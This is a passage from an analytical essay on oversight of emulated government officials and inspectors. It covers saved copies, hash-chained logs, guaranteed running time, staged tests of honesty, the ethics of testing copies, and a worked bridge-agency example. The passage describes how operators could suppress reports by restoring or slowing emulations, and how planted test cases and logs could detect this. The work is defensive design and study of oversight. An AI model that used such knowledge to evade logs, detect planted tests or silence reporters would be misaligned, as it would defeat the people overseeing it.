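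All three proposals protect privacy by restoring the inspector to an earlier state or ending her, which is also what a hostile operator would do to silence her. An inspector who has forgotten her inspection cannot object if somebody suppresses her report, or notice that the same contractor has appeared in three audits. One remedy, borrowed from registered mail, is to let her forget only after the overseer has sent back a signed receipt for her report.

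### Saved copies, logs and time to speak

If an outside body holds regular saved copies of an emulated official, her manager cannot make her knowledge disappear by deleting her. The overseer could start the latest copy and ask what she had been working on. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own time. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full state of the most advanced AI systems whenever someone ends them, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the running budget on this may be reasonable. Their aim is to leave open the possibility of reviving those systems for their own sake, so using stored copies as evidence would go beyond their recommendation.

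The outside body would have to receive the copies automatically, because an agency asked to hand them over could leave out the important one. Holding the copies would also give the outside body the power to interrogate or sell her. Hanson says emulations would fear such "mind theft" because it could lead to slavery, torture and exposed secrets. The outside body could encrypt the copies and divide the key among five custodians, any three of whom could open a file together. Reading her mind illicitly would then take three corrupt custodians, and she could still be rescued if two were missing.

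The overseer also needs to know when to look. A log of every start, stop, speed change and edit would show, for example, that an operator had restored the noon copy at ten past three. To make tampering with the log detectable, each entry would include a short code calculated from all the earlier entries, and the operator would send the latest code to outsiders every few minutes. If he later changed an old entry, the codes would no longer match those he had already sent. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their own copy history. Sending the codes to an overseer is an extrapolation from how auditors check accounts against a bank's records.

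Such a log proves that nobody has changed the entries, but not that they are complete. An operator could run an unrecorded copy on a spare machine, so the hardware would have to prevent any emulation from running without being logged. Someone must also read the log, but an office that created and ended thousands of copies a day for short tasks could easily hide one suspicious restart among them.

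If an edit appears in the log, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of the same mind observe the edit's effects and approve or veto it. The earlier copy knows better than any outsider how she used to think. But she may object to a change that her later self had good reasons to want, and she needs an honest account of what has happened since she was saved.

An official who has reported wrongdoing also needs time to explain it. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. A guarantee of running time that starts when an emulation files a report would be closer to the 30 days' notice that Congress must receive before a President removes an IG, though it extrapolates from that rule.

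For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, 30 days pass in 43 minutes, and a legislator might miss the whole period. If the law counted only calendar days, an operator could slow the emulation until she had almost no time to think. The guarantee would have to set a minimum for both calendar time and the time she experiences, and let her contact the overseer throughout. At the $40,000 an hour that the LessWrong memo estimated for running an emulation at human speed, 30 days would cost about $29 million. Even if the price fell a thousandfold, an official whose job was about to end could gain another month by reporting something trivial.

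### Inspectors from several templates

Inspectors from a second template are less likely to stay silent for the same reason as the first. A mix of templates is also harder to manipulate. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with exact copies of a mind could use them to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack and then use it on every copy. For example, a manager who had to explain the copied readings might test 10,000 versions of an excuse on a saved copy of one engineer. A version that satisfied her would probably satisfy her other copies too. If the inspectors came from three templates, he would need an excuse that worked on all three or a separate one for each.

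This safeguard fails if one operator controls all the templates, because he can pause all three kinds of inspector. It also depends on who volunteers to be scanned. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of specialists in preserving bodies and brains, notes that people who believe the emulation would really be them may worry more about running on a system controlled by someone with other interests. Cautious people might make good inspectors, but they would be the most likely to refuse a scan.

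The overseer also has to choose the templates, and may know too little to choose well. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties who distrust each other would build to enforce an agreement. If the more skilled party builds the system, that party may hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting the less skilled party design the system and the more skilled party inspect it. In an agency's case, the legislature would pick and train the inspector, and the agency could examine her for security risks but not substitute its own candidate. The method fails if the legislature cannot produce an inspector good enough for the job.

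### Staged wrongdoing

Testing copies of an inspector in staged situations, as Shulman suggests, could show whether she reports what she finds. If she reports all of 100 varied cases that fairly sample a certain kind of wrongdoing, an overseer can be 95% confident that she would fail to report fewer than about 3% of such cases. Running one case 100 times would show only how reliably she handles that case.

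A passing result applies only to the copy the testers used, as it was when they saved it. An inspector who has spent a year among the agency's staff may have changed, or an operator may have replaced her, so an overseer would have to keep testing the inspector who is actually working. The test is also weak evidence of courage unless she believes that reporting could get her deleted, and testers can't make her believe that without frightening her.

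The overseer can also use staged cases to test the channel, by planting a false reading in the agency's records and waiting to see whether a report arrives. If the operator blocks one report in five, the chance that ten planted cases all get through is about 11%, so ten tests would probably expose him. But he must not be able to tell the planted cases from real ones, or he will let the tests through and block the rest.

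Testing on this scale raises a moral problem. Giving each of 20 officials 100 one-hour tests would create 2,000 hours of experience, about a working year, and testers might end each copy after her hour. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so each repetition of a frightening test adds to the harm. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether deleting an emulated person's file would be murder.

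Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, doubts that copies would accept their end as calmly as he expects, since each would be a fully aware person with her own identity. Asking for consent beforehand helps only partly. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could agree to everything and be copied to create an enormous exploited class. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment because a backup will replace her, though current research ethics would forbid it.

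Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be very hard to avoid both creating dangerous AI systems and mistreating those that deserve moral consideration. Testing inspectors is a small example of this conflict, since the most informative tests are often the cruellest. Planting occasional false readings in an inspector's ordinary work would avoid most of the harm, because it doesn't require creating or ending a copy. But it would produce far fewer results, perhaps ten a year instead of 100 in an afternoon.

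### Twenty officials and a board

Suppose a bridge agency has 20 emulated officials. Ten are copies of Ines, an engineer, and check readings. The other ten are copies of Tomas, an administrator, and handle contracts. Their inspector, Ruth, comes from a third template. They all run day and night at 100 times human speed. A board of five ordinary people, none of them an engineer, oversees the agency.

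At two o'clock on Monday afternoon, the seventh copy of Ines notices that one bridge's readings repeat last year's. She writes to Ruth and attaches both sets of readings, but her message has to leave a computer the agency runs. If the agency's director has told the operator to watch for such messages, he can hold this one, restore her from a copy saved five minutes earlier and give her a corrected file. At her speed, those five minutes last three seconds in the outside world. No human could intervene in time, so any protection has to be automatic. If the director succeeds, neither Ruth nor the board will know there was a case.

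If the message gets through, Ruth asks the agency for the original readings and compares them with the ones she received. It then matters who controls the computer she runs on. If the agency does, it can slow her down or replace her with a copy saved before the message arrived. If the audit office does, the agency can still send false records, but Ines's attachment would contradict them.

Ruth's report reaches the board that afternoon, and the board meets at ten the next morning. By then, nearly 12 weeks have passed for Ines and Ruth. The board compares the two years' readings, finds that they match to the last decimal, and sends a human crew to measure the bridge. The operator doesn't control the crew's instruments, but he still controls whether Ines is available to answer the board's questions, unless someone else holds a recent copy of her or the law guarantees her running time.

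The table gives invented chances for each step under three arrangements.

| Step | Agency runs every computer | Audit office runs only Ruth's | Audit office runs them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines decides to report | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Her message gets out | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| Ruth confirms it and tells the board | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| The board acts | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| All four steps succeed | 8% | 15% | 48% |

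Protecting only the inspector leaves the chance of success at 15%, because most reports never reach her. Even if every copy of Ines were certain to report, the chance would rise only to 19%. Who controls the officials' own computers matters most in this example, though it would matter less with a less watchful operator.

An audit office that ran every computer could read, edit or delete every official in the government, so the board might prefer to let the agency run its officials while the audit office controlled the logs, the saved copies and a separate line for outgoing messages. The director could still delete the seventh copy of Ines, but her message would already have been sent, and the board could restart her from a copy saved a few seconds earlier.
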